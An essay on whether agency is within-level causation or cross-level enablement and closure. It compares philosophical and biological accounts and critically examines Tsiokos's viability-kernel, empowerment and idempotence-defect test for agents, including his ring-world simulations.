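# Is Agency a Causal Property Within One Level, or a Matter of Enablement and Closure Across Levels?

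## Two questions about an agent: what makes it one, and what difference it makes

An agent is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who throws a stone is an agent and the stone is not. Philosophers have mostly studied agency as intentional action, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces to Aristotle and Hume. Biologists, roboticists and computer scientists apply the word more widely, to bacteria, firms and programs, but disagree about what kind of property agency is.

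*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses a thrown stone to separate two questions about agency. The first is what must already hold for there to be a thrower who can do something. The second is whether, given the thrower, the act changes anything. The second seems easy to answer, because without the throw the stone would still be at the thrower's feet. That answer assumes the scene contains a thrower, a stone and an act of throwing, and not just many particles pushing one another.

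### The throw, described twice

A physicist could describe the scene by the position and velocity of every molecule. A coach would use the angle of release, the speed of the arm and where the stone lands. Each description is a *level*, with its own variables and its own rules for how they change. A *lens* maps detailed states to coarser ones. A lens that records the landing place to the nearest metre treats two throws as the same if they land a few centimetres apart, so the choice of lens determines which differences exist at the coarser level.

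The stone cannot land in a different place unless the molecules differ in some way, but many arrangements of molecules would put it in the same place. This one-way dependence is called *supervenience*. A lens guarantees it, because a map sends each detailed state to exactly one coarse state. Supervenience alone does not show that the coach's variables cause anything.

Suppose somebody wants to know whether the angle of release affects where a stone lands. Watching may not be enough, because if people throw low on windy days, wind and angle vary together, and either could explain where the stones land. An *intervention* sets the variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. For example, a machine could hold the arm and release the stone at thirty degrees whatever the weather. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses causal models in which an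 intervention replaces the equation that normally gives the variable its value with a constant.

The angle makes a difference if setting it differently changes the landing place, or even just the probabilities of the possible landing places. *Difference-making* is relative to an outcome. With a high wall a metre in front of the thrower, every stone drops at the foot of the wall, so the angle no longer makes a difference to the landing place (to the nearest metre), though it still makes a difference to where the stone hits the wall. The thrower's *interface* with what lies outside her is the set of variables through which she acts on it, here the swing of her arm and the moment her hand opens.

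The arm causes the stone to move, but the muscles do not contract first and then cause the arm's swing as a separate event. Muscle, tendon and bone, suitably arranged, are the arm, and their joint movement is the swing. This relation between a whole and its organised parts is called *constitution*, and most philosophers do not count it as causal. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) argue in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems* that a whole supervenes on the configuration of its constituents, not on the constituents taken separately.

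The thrower's heart contributes in yet another way, called *enablement*. By supplying the muscles with oxygen, it sustains the conditions for there to be a thrower and a throw at all, but it does not determine where the stone goes. Whether enablement is distinct from causation is open to dispute, since no stone would fly if the heart stopped, and much of the argument about agency depends on the answer.

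### Three positions

On one view, agency is causation among variables at a single level. Taken loosely, this would make anything that causes something an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records this very broad sense as well as narrower ones. Defenders of the view look for a particular causal pattern. The standard theory in philosophy, which grew out of Donald Davidson's work in the 1960s, holds that a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as a desire, a belief or an intention, cause it in the right way. "In the right way" has proved hard to define. Davidson imagined a climber who intends to drop the man hanging from his rope by loosening his grip. The intention unnerves him and his grip slackens by itself, so the intention causes the movement even though the climber does not act.

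Kenton and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, instead define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Neither this test nor the standard theory addresses what keeps the system in existence.

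Others locate agency exactly there. Kant described an organism as a thing whose parts produce one another, and since about the 1970s theoretical biologists have tried to turn the idea into science. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) defines an agent, roughly, as a self-maintaining organisation that regulates its interactions with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) defends much the same view. Making a difference is still necessary on this view, because the organism has to do something, but it is not sufficient. A Parkinson's tremor starts in the person and can knock over a glass, but on this view it is not an action, because it responds to no need or goal of the organisation that produces it.

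Tsiokos keeps both ingredients but separates them. He uses *agenthood* for enablement, meaning that a stable thing with an inside, an outside and an interface has to exist before "action" names a variable. He uses *agency* more narrowly than the other authors do, for difference-making within a level once that thing exists. He measures each separately in a small simulated world.

Like the organisational view, this account requires both persistence and activity. But Barandiaran and colleagues also require the activity to help keep the system going, whereas Tsiokos does not. On Tsiokos's account, an agent could maintain itself through some of its actions and change the world through others that do nothing for its survival.

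### Where the positions disagree

A thermostat switches a heater on and off, which changes the temperature of the room, so it is an agent if agency requires only making a difference. Kenton and colleagues also require that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. If the heater were altered to cool the room, an existing thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder, so by their account the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

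The organisational view should deny more firmly that a thermostat is an agent. A thermostat neither makes nor repairs its parts, and the temperature it maintains is someone else's goal. Barandiaran and colleagues raise the same objection about robots, whose standard of good performance comes from a designer or observer. Tsiokos remarks that many controlled systems can act but do not persist autonomously, and a thermostat seems to be one of them.

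A candle flame, unlike a thermostat, helps to maintain itself, because its heat melts the wax and draws up the fuel it burns. Yet *Living systems* opens by observing that nobody says a flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve itself. Barandiaran makes a similar point about tornadoes and Bénard cells, the regular currents that form in a thin layer of liquid heated from below. These patterns help to sustain themselves, but they cannot control the conditions they depend on, and they vanish when the weather changes or the heat stops. The organisational accounts require regulation as well, since self-maintenance alone would make the flame an agent. The test of Kenton and colleagues also excludes the flame, for another reason: the flame has no policy that would change if its heat had other effects.

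A bacterium swims up a sugar gradient by changing how its flagella, the filaments that propel it, rotate. Barandiaran and colleagues consider the bacterium a clear case of an agent, at least where its swimming depends on its metabolism. It is hard to see how it could be an agent on the standard theory, unless bacteria have beliefs and intentions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a defender of the theory can reply that it covers only intentional agency and leaves room for a more basic kind.

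Applied to the bacterium, the test of Kenton and colleagues turns on a biological detail. Imagine that sugar stopped nourishing it. If the swimming responds only to the concentration of sugar outside, the bacterium goes on climbing the gradient, much as the thermostat goes on calling for heat, and only natural selection would alter the response, over generations. If the swimming responds to the state of the metabolism, the behaviour changes within one lifetime, and the bacterium plausibly passes without help from its ancestors. (One could object that this is still a fixed rule, with one more input.)

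A person who is alive and awake but completely paralysed cannot act on anything around her. She has lost her agency if agency means making a difference in the outside world, but kept all of it if agency is only self-maintenance. Few authors hold either view this simply. Defenders of the standard theory can allow for mental actions, such as making a decision, so she may still act without moving.

Barandiaran and colleagues define agency relative to a particular coupling, meaning one channel of exchange between a system and its environment. When a cat warms her kitten or a surgeon operates on a patient, the kitten and the patient are living individuals who benefit from the exchange, but the cat and the surgeon are the ones acting. Similarly, when nurses care for the paralysed person, they seem to be the ones acting. She may still be an agent in her exchange with the air. If she breathes unaided,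 her body regulates that exchange and lives by doing so, which is close to what the definition requires.

Tsiokos's distinction fits her most directly, because she persists but her interface does not work. However, his working definition of an agent also requires some difference-making, so by that definition she is a maintained thing but not an agent. This is a little awkward, since persistence was supposed to be the mark of agenthood.

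Each of these verdicts depends on a disputed definition, so counting them will not decide between the positions. The thermostat and the paralysed person are still a problem for the view that agency is a single property, because the thermostat has effects but does not maintain itself, and the reverse is true of the paralysed person. Defenders of the organisational view can reply that actions are part of self-maintenance. It is less clear whether this holds for everything people ordinarily call an action, such as throwing a stone for fun.

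### Four meanings of "closure"

The word "closure" turns up throughout this literature, and writers use it for at least four different things.

*Organisational closure* is a concept from the theory of living things. It rests on the notion of a *constraint*, which is something that channels a process while staying unchanged by it over the relevant time. A sieve is a constraint on flour because the size of its holes determines which grains get through, and sifting leaves the sieve unchanged. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, take an organism to be a set of constraints that depend on and maintain one another. In a simple cell, the membrane holds the reacting molecules together, and their reactions produce new membrane. A sieve, by contrast, does not help maintain the factory that made it. A cell can be closed in this sense while constantly taking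 in food and giving off waste.

Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, list eight related notions that scientists have proposed since the 1950s and complain that people confuse organisational closure with feedback loops, self-organisation and recursive algorithms. A thermostat shows how feedback differs from closure. The room's temperature operates the switch and the switch changes the temperature, but nothing in that loop makes a switch.

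The *causal closure of physics* is a thesis about the physical world as a whole, and Mossio and colleagues say in a footnote that their own closure is unrelated to it. In the version they quote from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, a physical event that has a cause at some moment has a physical cause at that moment. We can therefore trace the stone's flight back through physical causes alone. The thesis matters to agency because it supports Kim's exclusion argument, which holds that higher-level causes are redundant.

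In mathematics, a closure operation never removes anything, never gives a smaller result for a larger starting set, and changes nothing when repeated. One example is starting with a few towns and adding every town that a driver can reach from them by road, since repeating the step adds no more towns. Tsiokos tests only for the last property, called idempotence. He lets a system run for a fixed time from each coarse state, notes the coarse state in which it most often ends up, and checks whether a second round from there leads anywhere else. If it does not, the coarse states behave like stable objects.

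A level can also be closed in the sense that its own variables are enough to predict its future. The stone in flight is nearly closed in this sense, because we can predict its path from its position, velocity, gravity and air drag, and knowing what each molecule inside it is doing would add almost nothing. Tsiokos also calls his levels "closures" and seems to mean something like this, though he does not make prediction part of the definition.

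A system can be closed in one of these senses but not another. The flying stone has a nearly self-sufficient description but no organisational closure. A bacterium has organisational closure, but we can't predict its next hour from its own variables alone, because somebody may add an antibiotic to the dish.

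## An account that keeps the two questions apart

Ioannis Tsiokos published the working paper *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* in January 2026. It is part of a series that applies one general theory of emergence to life, physics, mathematics, geometry and time. The "six birds" are six operations in that theory, such as restricting which moves are possible or keeping track of a resource. To follow his account of agents, readers mainly need two of the theory's concepts, a layer and an object within a layer.

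### Layers and the objects in them

Tsiokos uses "layer", or sometimes "theory", to mean a level together with a rule for what counts as an object there. *Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) starts from a finite set of detailed states and a lens. To apply the rule, one takes a description of the system, lets the system run for a chosen time, looks at the result through the lens, and replaces it with a standard representative of whatever the lens recorded. An object is a description that this procedure leaves unchanged (mathematically, a fixed point).

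Suppose a lens records only whether there is an ice cube or a puddle on a kitchen table. The ice cube remains an ice cube over one second but turns into a puddle over two hours, so it is an object on the shorter timescale but not on the longer one. Tsiokos shows that a finer lens can reveal stable objects that a coarser one had merged, but can also lose objects if the system moves between the finer categories too quickly.

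Tsiokos takes agents to be objects that last by maintaining themselves, as a thrower does when her body repairs itself and replaces what it uses up. An ice cube in a freezer, by contrast, lasts because its surroundings don't disturb it. Tsiokos stresses that the agent is an object inside a layer, not the layer itself.

His distinction between agenthood and agency follows from this picture. Agenthood concerns the relation between layers, because processes among the detailed states have to produce a lasting thing in the coarser description. Agency, in his narrow sense, concerns only the coarser layer. For example, the thrower's heartbeat is part of her agenthood, while her angle of release is part of her agency.

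### States, actions and a budget

The formal definitions apply to a system with finitely many states that changes in discrete steps. At each step the system takes some action $m$ in its current state $s$, and chance may play a part in what follows. The *controlled transition kernel* is the table of all these chances,

$$P(s' \mid s, m),$$

where each entry is the probability that the next state is $s'$. A state covers the agent and its surroundings together, so for the thrower it would include both the condition of her arm and the position of the stone. The table has entries for every action in every state, even actions that the system never takes, so it already contains the answers to questions about interventions on the action.

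Some actions may be too expensive. Tsiokos therefore includes a *ledger* in the state, a balance $r(s)$ that the system spends and replenishes. The affordable actions are

$$A(s) = \{\, m : \text{cost}(m) \le r(s) \,\}.$$

A command that requires more than the ledger's balance has no effect. An exhausted thrower may want to throw again, but if she cannot lift the stone, throwing is not one of her actions at that moment. The ledger is an abstract resource, and Tsiokos does not tie it to energy or any other physical quantity.

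### The states in which a system can last

The *viability kernel* is the largest set of safe states in which every state has an allowed action that keeps the system in the set. A car two metres from a wall and heading towards it at 100 kilometres an hour is undamaged, but its state is outside the kernel because nothing the driver does can prevent a crash. The viability kernel is a set of states, unlike the transition kernel, which is a table of probabilities.

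The idea comes from viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in a 1991 book. Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2009) apply it to hake and anchovy off Peru in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*. A pair of fish stocks belongs to the viability kernel if some sequence of catches would keep both the stocks and the catches above chosen minimums forever. Stocks that are above their minimums today can still lie outside the kernel if every sequence of large enough catches would eventually push one of them below its minimum.

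Tsiokos computes the kernel by trimming. He begins with the set $K_0$ of all safe states (in most of his simulations, those with at least one unit left in the ledger). Then he removes every state from which no affordable action is certain to lead back into the set. This may strand other states, whose only good action led to a state that has just gone, so he repeats the step until nothing more drops out. One round of trimming is

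$$V(K) = \{\, s \in K : \text{for some } m \in A(s),\ P(s' \mid s, m) = 0 \text{ for every } s' \notin K \,\},$$

and each round starts from the result of the last, $K_{n+1} = V(K_n)$. With finitely many states the process has to stop, and the set $K$ at which it stops satisfies $V(K) = K$.

The empty set also satisfies that equation, so the definition needs the *greatest* fixed point. To see that trimming finds it, suppose that $X$ is a set of safe states with $V(X) = X$. Every state in $X$ has an action that the available resources allow and that leads back into $X$. Trimming starts with all of $X$ present, so no round can remove any of it, and $X$ lies inside the final $K$. Tsiokos checked the general form of this argument in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

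A finite list of states makes the calculation exact. For systems with continuous states, programs usually approximate the kernel on a grid, and *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out that a finite grid can misclassify unsafe states as safe. Tsiokos's version also treats an action with any chance of leading outside the set, even one in a million, as leading outside it.

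### How much difference the actions can make

For difference-making, Tsiokos uses *empowerment*, a measure of how much control any animal or robot has, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced in *Empowerment*. They started partly from the board game Othello, where a player with more available moves tends to be better off. But counting moves is a poor measure of control in general, because several moves may have the same result and one move may have several possible results. So they borrowed a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. They treat the action as a message sent and the later state as the message received, and calculate the *capacity* of this channel, which is the most information, in bits, that the received message can carry about the one sent.

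In Tsiokos's version the input is a sequence $\mathbf{m}$ of $H$ actions whose total cost fits within the starting balance. The output $y$ is what a chosen lens records about the outside after $H$ steps. If $W(y \mid \mathbf{m})$ is the probability of $y$ after the sequence $\mathbf{m}$ from state $s$, then

$$\text{Emp}_H(s) = \max_{p} \sum_{\mathbf{m},\,y} p(\mathbf{m})\, W(y \mid \mathbf{m}) \log_2 \frac{W(y \mid \mathbf{m})}{\sum_{\mathbf{m}'} p(\mathbf{m}')\, W(y \mid \mathbf{m}')}.$$

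The fraction compares how likely an outcome is after one sequence with how likely it is overall, when sequences occur with probabilities $p$. If every sequence leads to the same distribution of outcomes, all the fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the system has no empowerment. When each sequence has only one possible outcome, the formula gives the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, so two outcomes give 1 bit and four give 2 bits (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*).

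Chance lowers the capacity. Suppose a thrower can either throw a stone at a pond or keep hold of it, and half her throws fall short. Someone who later finds the stone in the pond knows she threw it, but if it is not there, they cannot be sure whether she kept it or threw it short. The capacity is about 0.32 bits, which she would reach by throwing 40 percent of the time.

The figure holds even if nobody actually throws 40 percent of the time. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, emphasise that empowerment measures only the potential flow of information, not what the agent actually does. Other things being equal, a person who never throws has as much empowerment as one who throws all day. The maximum over $p$ also makes the measure causal. Ordinary mutual information is symmetric, so the angle of a throw can carry information about the wind just as the wind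 carries information about the angle. Klyubin and colleagues point out that capacity, by contrast, presupposes complete control over the input, so it treats the action as if an intervention had set it.

Klyubin and colleagues measured the channel from an agent's actions to its own sensors, so they don't count control whose results the agent never perceives. In their example, a neurosurgeon may see that you can make a certain neuron fire, but you will never know you have that control if you never perceive any result. Tsiokos instead measures the channel to variables outside the agent, whether or not the agent can sense them, and this change matters for agency. A blindfolded thrower who gets no feedback about where her stones land has no empowerment over the landing place on the sensor version, but plenty on his. The original paper allows for other choices of output, so his version is a variant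 rather than a departure. His choice suits a theory of difference-making because the thrower affects where the stones land whether or not anyone observes it.

Fixing the whole sequence of actions in advance leaves out the agent's ability to respond to what happens along the way. A driver who watches the road can reliably reach places that she could not if she had to decide every turn of the wheel before setting off. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore prefer a form of empowerment in which each action may depend on what has happened so far. Its value is never lower than that of the fixed-sequence form, and the two are equal for a single step when the output is the next state.

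Empowerment also does not measure whether the differences matter to anyone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct environments in which one interface gives a person unlimited capacity over things irrelevant to every goal she might have, and maximising empowerment favours it over an interface that would serve those goals. Tsiokos accepts this limitation. He does not offer empowerment as a theory of goals, and says a system can have a lot of it and still be aimless.

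### Whether the coarse description is stable

The last measure applies to the agent as an object in its layer. Tsiokos picks a lens, a time span $\tau$ and a policy for the system to follow. Many detailed states may share one coarse label $x$, so he starts from all of them with equal probability, runs the system for $\tau$ steps, and writes $E(x)$ for the coarse label in which it most often ends up. The *idempotence defect* is the share of labels for which a second round leads somewhere new:

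$$\text{Def}(E) = \frac{\text{number of labels } x \text{ with } E(E(x)) \ne E(x)}{\text{number of labels}}.$$

A defect of 0 means every label has settled after one round. The result depends on the policy. Tsiokos intends this because a maintained object holds together only while something maintains it.

Tsiokos's general theory has a more sensitive version of the defect, which uses whole probability distributions instead of the most likely label. It is the largest gap between the distributions after one round and after two, where the gap is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. He proves that if every standard representative keeps its own label through one round with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, the defect is at most $\varepsilon$. But he warns that a defect of zero may mean very little, because a procedure that turns everything into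 the same state has zero defect and leaves only one object.

### The three-part test, applied to three states

Tsiokos uses these measures to define an agent relative to a choice of lenses, time spans and maintenance policy. Something is an agent if its viability kernel is not empty, its idempotence defect is low, and its empowerment is positive on the kernel. He gives no number for "low" and treats his results as comparisons between systems measured in the same way. He reports empowerment as the median over the states in the kernel.

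A system with three states shows how the parts of the test interact. States $a$ and $b$ are safe and $c$ is not. Each state has two actions, "stay" and "go", and both are free. From $b$, staying leads to $c$ with probability 0.1 and otherwise back to $b$, while going always leads to $c$. State $c$ is permanent. The lenses record the state exactly, so the example ignores the boundary between the agent and the outside. The cases differ only in what the two actions do at $a$.

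| Case | "Stay" at $a$ leads to | "Go" at $a$ leads to | Viability kernel | One-step capacity from $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$ | $b$ | $\{a\}$ | 1 bit |
| 2 | $a$ | $a$ | $\{a\}$ | 0 bits |
| 3 | $c$ | $b$ | empty | 1 bit |

In every case, trimming starts from $\{a, b\}$ and removes $b$ in the first round, because even the better action at $b$ has a 10 percent risk of leading to $c$. In case 1, $a$ remains because staying there is certain to lead back to $a$. The two actions at $a$ have different results, which gives 1 bit. Case 2 has the same kernel, but the two actions at $a$ have the same result, so the choice between them makes no difference.

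In case 3, "stay" leads from $a$ to $c$ and "go" leads to $b$. $a$ passes the first round because $b$ is still in the set. Once $b$ is gone, both actions at $a$ lead outside the set, so the second round removes $a$. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018), a study of robustness in systems such as walking robots, describes such states, from which a system can avoid immediate failure but not eventual failure. The two actions at $a$ still lead to different states, so the channel from $a$ carries 1 bit even though the kernel is empty.

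Costs could empty the kernel in case 1 too. If staying at $a$ cost one unit and nothing refilled the ledger, any starting balance would eventually run out. Each state would then have to include the balance, and trimming would remove $a$ with no units left, then $a$ with one unit, and so on.

The idempotence defect barely distinguishes these cases. If the system always stays, $b$ most likely remains $b$ after one step, and $c$ never changes. State $a$ remains $a$ in cases 1 and 2, but in case 3 it becomes $c$ and stays there. The defect is therefore 0 in all three cases. The more sensitive version does detect the leak from $b$, because the probability of still being in $b$ is 0.9 after one round and 0.81 after two, giving a defect of 0.09.

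If the system in case 1 instead always goes, $a$ leads to $b$ and then to $c$, so one label in three has not settled and the defect is one third. Over two steps at a time, the same policy takes every state to $c$, which is failure, and the defect falls back to 0. This is the trivial kind of stability that Tsiokos warns about.

With the policy of always staying, case 1 passes the whole test. Case 2 fails because it lacks empowerment, and case 3 fails because it lacks a kernel.

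### Credit for leaving the kernel

The single bit in case 1 depends on "go", and "go" takes the system out of its kernel. From $b$, its best option is to keep staying, which gives it about a 35 percent chance of avoiding $c$ for another ten steps. Tsiokos filters actions by their cost, but not by whether the system can be sure of surviving afterwards.

Viability theory has a stricter filter, the *viable controls*, which Ocaña Anaya and colleagues define as the controls in a state that keep the system inside the kernel. In case 1 the only viable control at $a$ is "stay". A channel with one possible input carries no information, so if Tsiokos restricted empowerment to viable controls, case 1 would score zero, like case 2.

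The effect is larger over two steps. From $a$ the system can stay twice and remain at $a$, stay and then go to $b$, or go twice and end in $c$. These three distinguishable outcomes give about 1.58 bits, although ending in $c$ is failure and only staying twice keeps the system in its kernel. The system therefore scores higher because it can destroy itself.

This conflicts with Tsiokos's own summary, in which an agent can steer outside futures *while remaining viable*. In case 1 the system cannot do both. The measure may still be right. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, yet stinging still seems to be something the bee does. If agency is only difference-making within a level, the measure should count fatal actions, and "while remaining viable" is too strong. If Tsiokos does mean that phrase, the measure needs the stricter filter. He could also report both figures. The difference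 between them, 1 bit in case 1, would show how much of a system's influence it can exercise only by giving up its guarantee of survival.

### What an empty kernel does to the score

In case 3 there is no kernel on which to measure empowerment, and Tsiokos sets it to zero by convention. He reasons that without something that lasts, there is no stable domain in which talk of actions makes sense. That may be a good reason, but channel capacity alone is not zero here, since at $a$ it still makes a difference whether the system stays or goes. Because the convention guarantees that the empowerment score is zero when there is no kernel, the score alone cannot show that difference-making depends on persistence.

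Some of the dependence appears even without the convention when capacity is measured over more steps. In case 3 the capacity from $a$ is 1 bit over one step, 0.76 bits over two and 0.24 bits over ten, because the system has usually reached $c$ by then whatever it did. A system that is falling apart, such as a dying animal, gradually loses its influence on the distant future but can still have a great deal of influence on the next moment.

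The kernel's strictness causes a more practical problem. Suppose a mouse has some tiny chance of dying in the next second whatever it does. Then no action is certain to keep it among the safe states, so its kernel is empty and it is not an agent. The same reasoning would exclude every mortal creature, unless the model leaves out unavoidable risks. Tsiokos acknowledges that his condition is conservative and suggests that some applications may need a version that tolerates risk.

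Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, had already defined one. Their kernel contains the states from which some policy keeps the system safe for a given period with at least a chosen probability. If the required probability is 80 percent, the kernel in case 3 is no longer empty over short periods. Over two steps it contains both $a$ and $b$, whose chances of staying safe are 90 and 81 percent. Over three steps $b$ drops out, and over four the kernel is empty again. Small risks add up over longer periods. In one of Doyen and De Lara's examples, a system starts in the middle of its safe range and has a 1 percent chance of a disturbance in each direction at every step. It has only about a 67 percent chance of staying within bounds for 40 steps.

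A version like this would include the mouse again. But someone would have to choose the probability and the period, and in case 3 those choices alone determine whether there is an agent. Tsiokos's strict kernel doesn't require these choices, although the modeller still has to decide which states are safe and which risks to include.

### What the test keeps apart

The three cases do show that persistence and difference-making can vary separately. Cases 1 and 2 have the same kernel and differ in empowerment, while cases 1 and 3 have the same one-step channel from $a$ and differ in their kernels. Someone who measured only one of the two would miss a real difference between systems. (Both measures come from the same table of transition probabilities, which bears on whether enabling is itself a kind of causing.)

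But Tsiokos's thesis is that *agenthood* and *agency* are separate, and his test does not draw the line between them. Case 2 is like the paralysed person. It persists at $a$, has two actions available and has a stable coarse description, so it seems to meet every requirement for agenthood, yet it fails the test because its actions change nothing. For anything that passes, the only remaining question about its agency is how much it has.

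Tsiokos could avoid this by dropping empowerment from the test. Case 2 would then be an agent without agency, which fits his thesis exactly. But very many things would then count as agents. A modeller could assign a boulder two "actions" that do nothing, and the boulder would count as an agent if it lasted and its description was stable. Tsiokos takes the interface as given rather than trying to discover it, so he has no other obvious way to exclude the boulder.

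He could instead keep the test and use a different term, such as "maintained objecthood", for what the kernel and the defect measure. This would preserve the distinction between existing as a stable thing and making a difference. Being an agent would then require both, so agency would depend on causation within a layer as well as enablement across layers.

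## What the ring-world experiments show

Tsiokos tests his three measures on a simulated system that can move a position left or right on a ring. The position is the only thing outside the system. It could be the system's own location or that of a stone the system pushes, and the mathematics would be the same. The system contains a damage bit, which is 1 when the system is damaged and 0 otherwise. Noise can cause damage, and a repair action can undo it. The system also has a phase, which alternates between two values, and a budget with periodic income. The world is small enough to calculate every result exactly from the transition probabilities instead of averaging over random runs.

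### Motion and schedules are not control

Two of the experiments check for false positives, and both use systems even simpler than the ring. In the first, the state keeps changing but the system has only one action, and its empowerment is 0 bits over one, two and three steps. The definition guarantees this result, because a channel with one possible input cannot carry information, but the result does confirm that the program doesn't count motion as control.

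The second check tests what happens when a schedule outside the system is mistaken for the system's action. Suppose a timer switches a street lamp on and off while a child underneath presses a disconnected button. A modeller who mistook the timer's setting for the child's action would credit the child with choosing between light and dark. Tsiokos builds a similar case, in which an external bit fixes the next outside state. The same calculation gives the system 0 bits of empowerment when he treats the bit as part of the surroundings and 1 bit when he labels it as the system's action.

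That 1 bit is a correct figure for the timer, since setting the timer differently would change the lamp. Intervening on the timer would therefore not expose the mistake, which is about whose variable it is. Tsiokos says that every later claim about empowerment must pass both checks. However, no one could run either check on an unfamiliar system. Tsiokos knows which variables are actions in the ring world because he wrote it.

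### When the order of moves matters

The next experiment compares two versions of the ring that differ only in whether the phase affects how far a move goes. For example, suppose a move covers one place in the first phase and two in the second. Starting in the first phase, right-then-left ends one place to the left, while left-then-right ends one place to the right. If every move covered one place, both sequences would end where they began. On a large enough ring without noise, two moves could reach four positions instead of three, which is 2 bits instead of about 1.58.

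Tsiokos finds the same pattern in his noisier world:

| Steps | Median empowerment, phase affects moves (bits) | Median empowerment, phase has no effect (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.049 | 1.049 |
| 2 | 1.661 | 1.122 |
| 3 | 1.633 | 1.103 |
| 4 | 1.689 | 1.086 |
| 5 | 1.663 | 1.072 |

A single move has no order, so the two versions are equal at one step. Neither column grows much after two steps, probably because longer sequences accumulate more noise and fewer of them fit within the starting budget.

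What the system can do depends here on how its surroundings respond, so this result does not follow from the definition of empowerment alone. If the phase pushed the position one place further right whichever move the system made, the order of moves still wouldn't matter and the capacity would not rise.

The system may need to know the phase to use this extra control. In the example above, starting in the second phase swaps the results of right-then-left and left-then-right. A system that couldn't sense the phase, and was equally likely to start in either, couldn't choose between those two positions, so its capacity would fall back to 1.58 bits. Tsiokos calculates empowerment separately for each starting state, including its phase, so the result may include control that the system can't use.

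In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues describe an agent as, at a minimum, something that responds to its past observations and acts to influence future ones. Empowerment covers only the influence on future observations.

Tsiokos also compares right-then-left with left-then-right from one undamaged state. When the phase affects moves, the two distributions of final positions differ by 0.672, so some set of positions is 67 percentage points more likely after one sequence than after the other. When the phase has no effect, he writes that the distributions coincide up to numerical tolerance, but he reports a difference of 0.096. That is too large to be numerical error in an exact calculation, so order probably still matters a little in that version.

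This could happen if damage made moves less reliable. The first move would then be slightly more reliable than the second, because damage might occur between them, and a system that went right first would tend to end up further right. The paper does not mention such an effect. The main comparison still holds, since 0.672 is seven times as large, but the control condition is not quite what Tsiokos describes.

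### Skill

In another version, the system has one of three skill levels, and a more skilled system slips less often when it moves. Actions use up no resources. Median empowerment over two steps is 0.73 bits at the lowest skill level, 1.00 at the middle level and 1.34 at the highest.

The rise is unsurprising, because random slips cannot make the outcome of a move more informative. Tsiokos compares fixed levels of skill, which doesn't require the system to learn, although he presents the rise as a result about learning.

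The experiment complicates his distinction between enablement and difference-making. He stresses that skill is more than stored information because it changes the transition probabilities themselves. Skill is thus a lasting condition that makes actions effective, which sounds like enablement, yet it shows up in his measure of difference-making.

### Does repair make the system an object?

Tsiokos next asks whether a coarse description of the system is stable. His lens records the position, budget and phase, but not the damage. He compares a policy that always moves right with one that repairs whenever the system is damaged and has enough budget, and otherwise moves right. Over two steps, the idempotence defect is 1, the worst possible score, without repair and 0 with it. He concludes that a thing must spend resources on maintenance to be a stable object.

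He uses two steps because the phase changes at every step, so no label could settle over a single step. But two steps don't solve the same problem for position. A system that always moves right is in a new place after two steps, and in another after four. As long as it kept moving, it would have a defect of 1 and count as unstable, even if nothing ever damaged it.

The defect can be 0 only if the position also settles. From every label, the system must most often reach a label that it returns to two steps later, with the position unchanged. The repairing policy makes this easier because it moves less. Half of the starting states behind each label are damaged, and in those the system spends its first step on repair if it can. The experiment therefore compares a system that keeps moving with one that mostly doesn't, so it cannot show whether repair or standing still lowers the defect. A third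 policy that neither moved nor repaired would help to separate the two effects.

The lens also fits poorly with the rest of the account. It is supposed to show whether the agent is a stable object, but it includes the position, the outside variable that the agent is supposed to change. The more effectively the system changes its surroundings, the less stable its label becomes. For example, a person who throws stones would count as less of an object because the stones had moved. A lens that recorded only the inside of the system would avoid this problem.

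### Noise and the cost of repair

To test how much repair can draw from the budget before the system is unable to last, Tsiokos varies the chance of damage from 0 to 0.7 and the units each repair uses from 0 to 7, in 64 combinations. He counts a state as safe here only if the system is undamaged and has at least one unit in its budget. The viability kernel ranges from 56 states to none. Median empowerment over two steps ranges from 2.32 bits, enough to choose reliably among five positions, down to 0. Both collapse along the same boundary, and he takes this to show that agency requires maintenance under noise.

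Part of that result comes from his conventions. He sets empowerment to 0 wherever the kernel is empty, so empowerment must vanish when the kernel does. And once "safe" means undamaged, a system exposed to damage cannot stay safe without a way to prevent or undo it. The definitions don't determine how many resources repair can require before the system can no longer sustain it, which depends on how many the system takes in.

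Tsiokos also writes that more noise makes the system harder to keep in the kernel, and that the kernel vanishes when the budget is too small for repair at the rate the noise requires. But his strict kernel ignores the size of a risk, so a 10 percent chance of damage counts the same as a 70 percent chance. At either probability, repair is the only action certain to leave the system undamaged, and the system must have enough budget for it at every step. The kernel should therefore depend on whether there is noise, not on how much. A kernel that tolerated some risk, like Doyen and De Lara's, would give the gradual boundary that Tsiokos describes.

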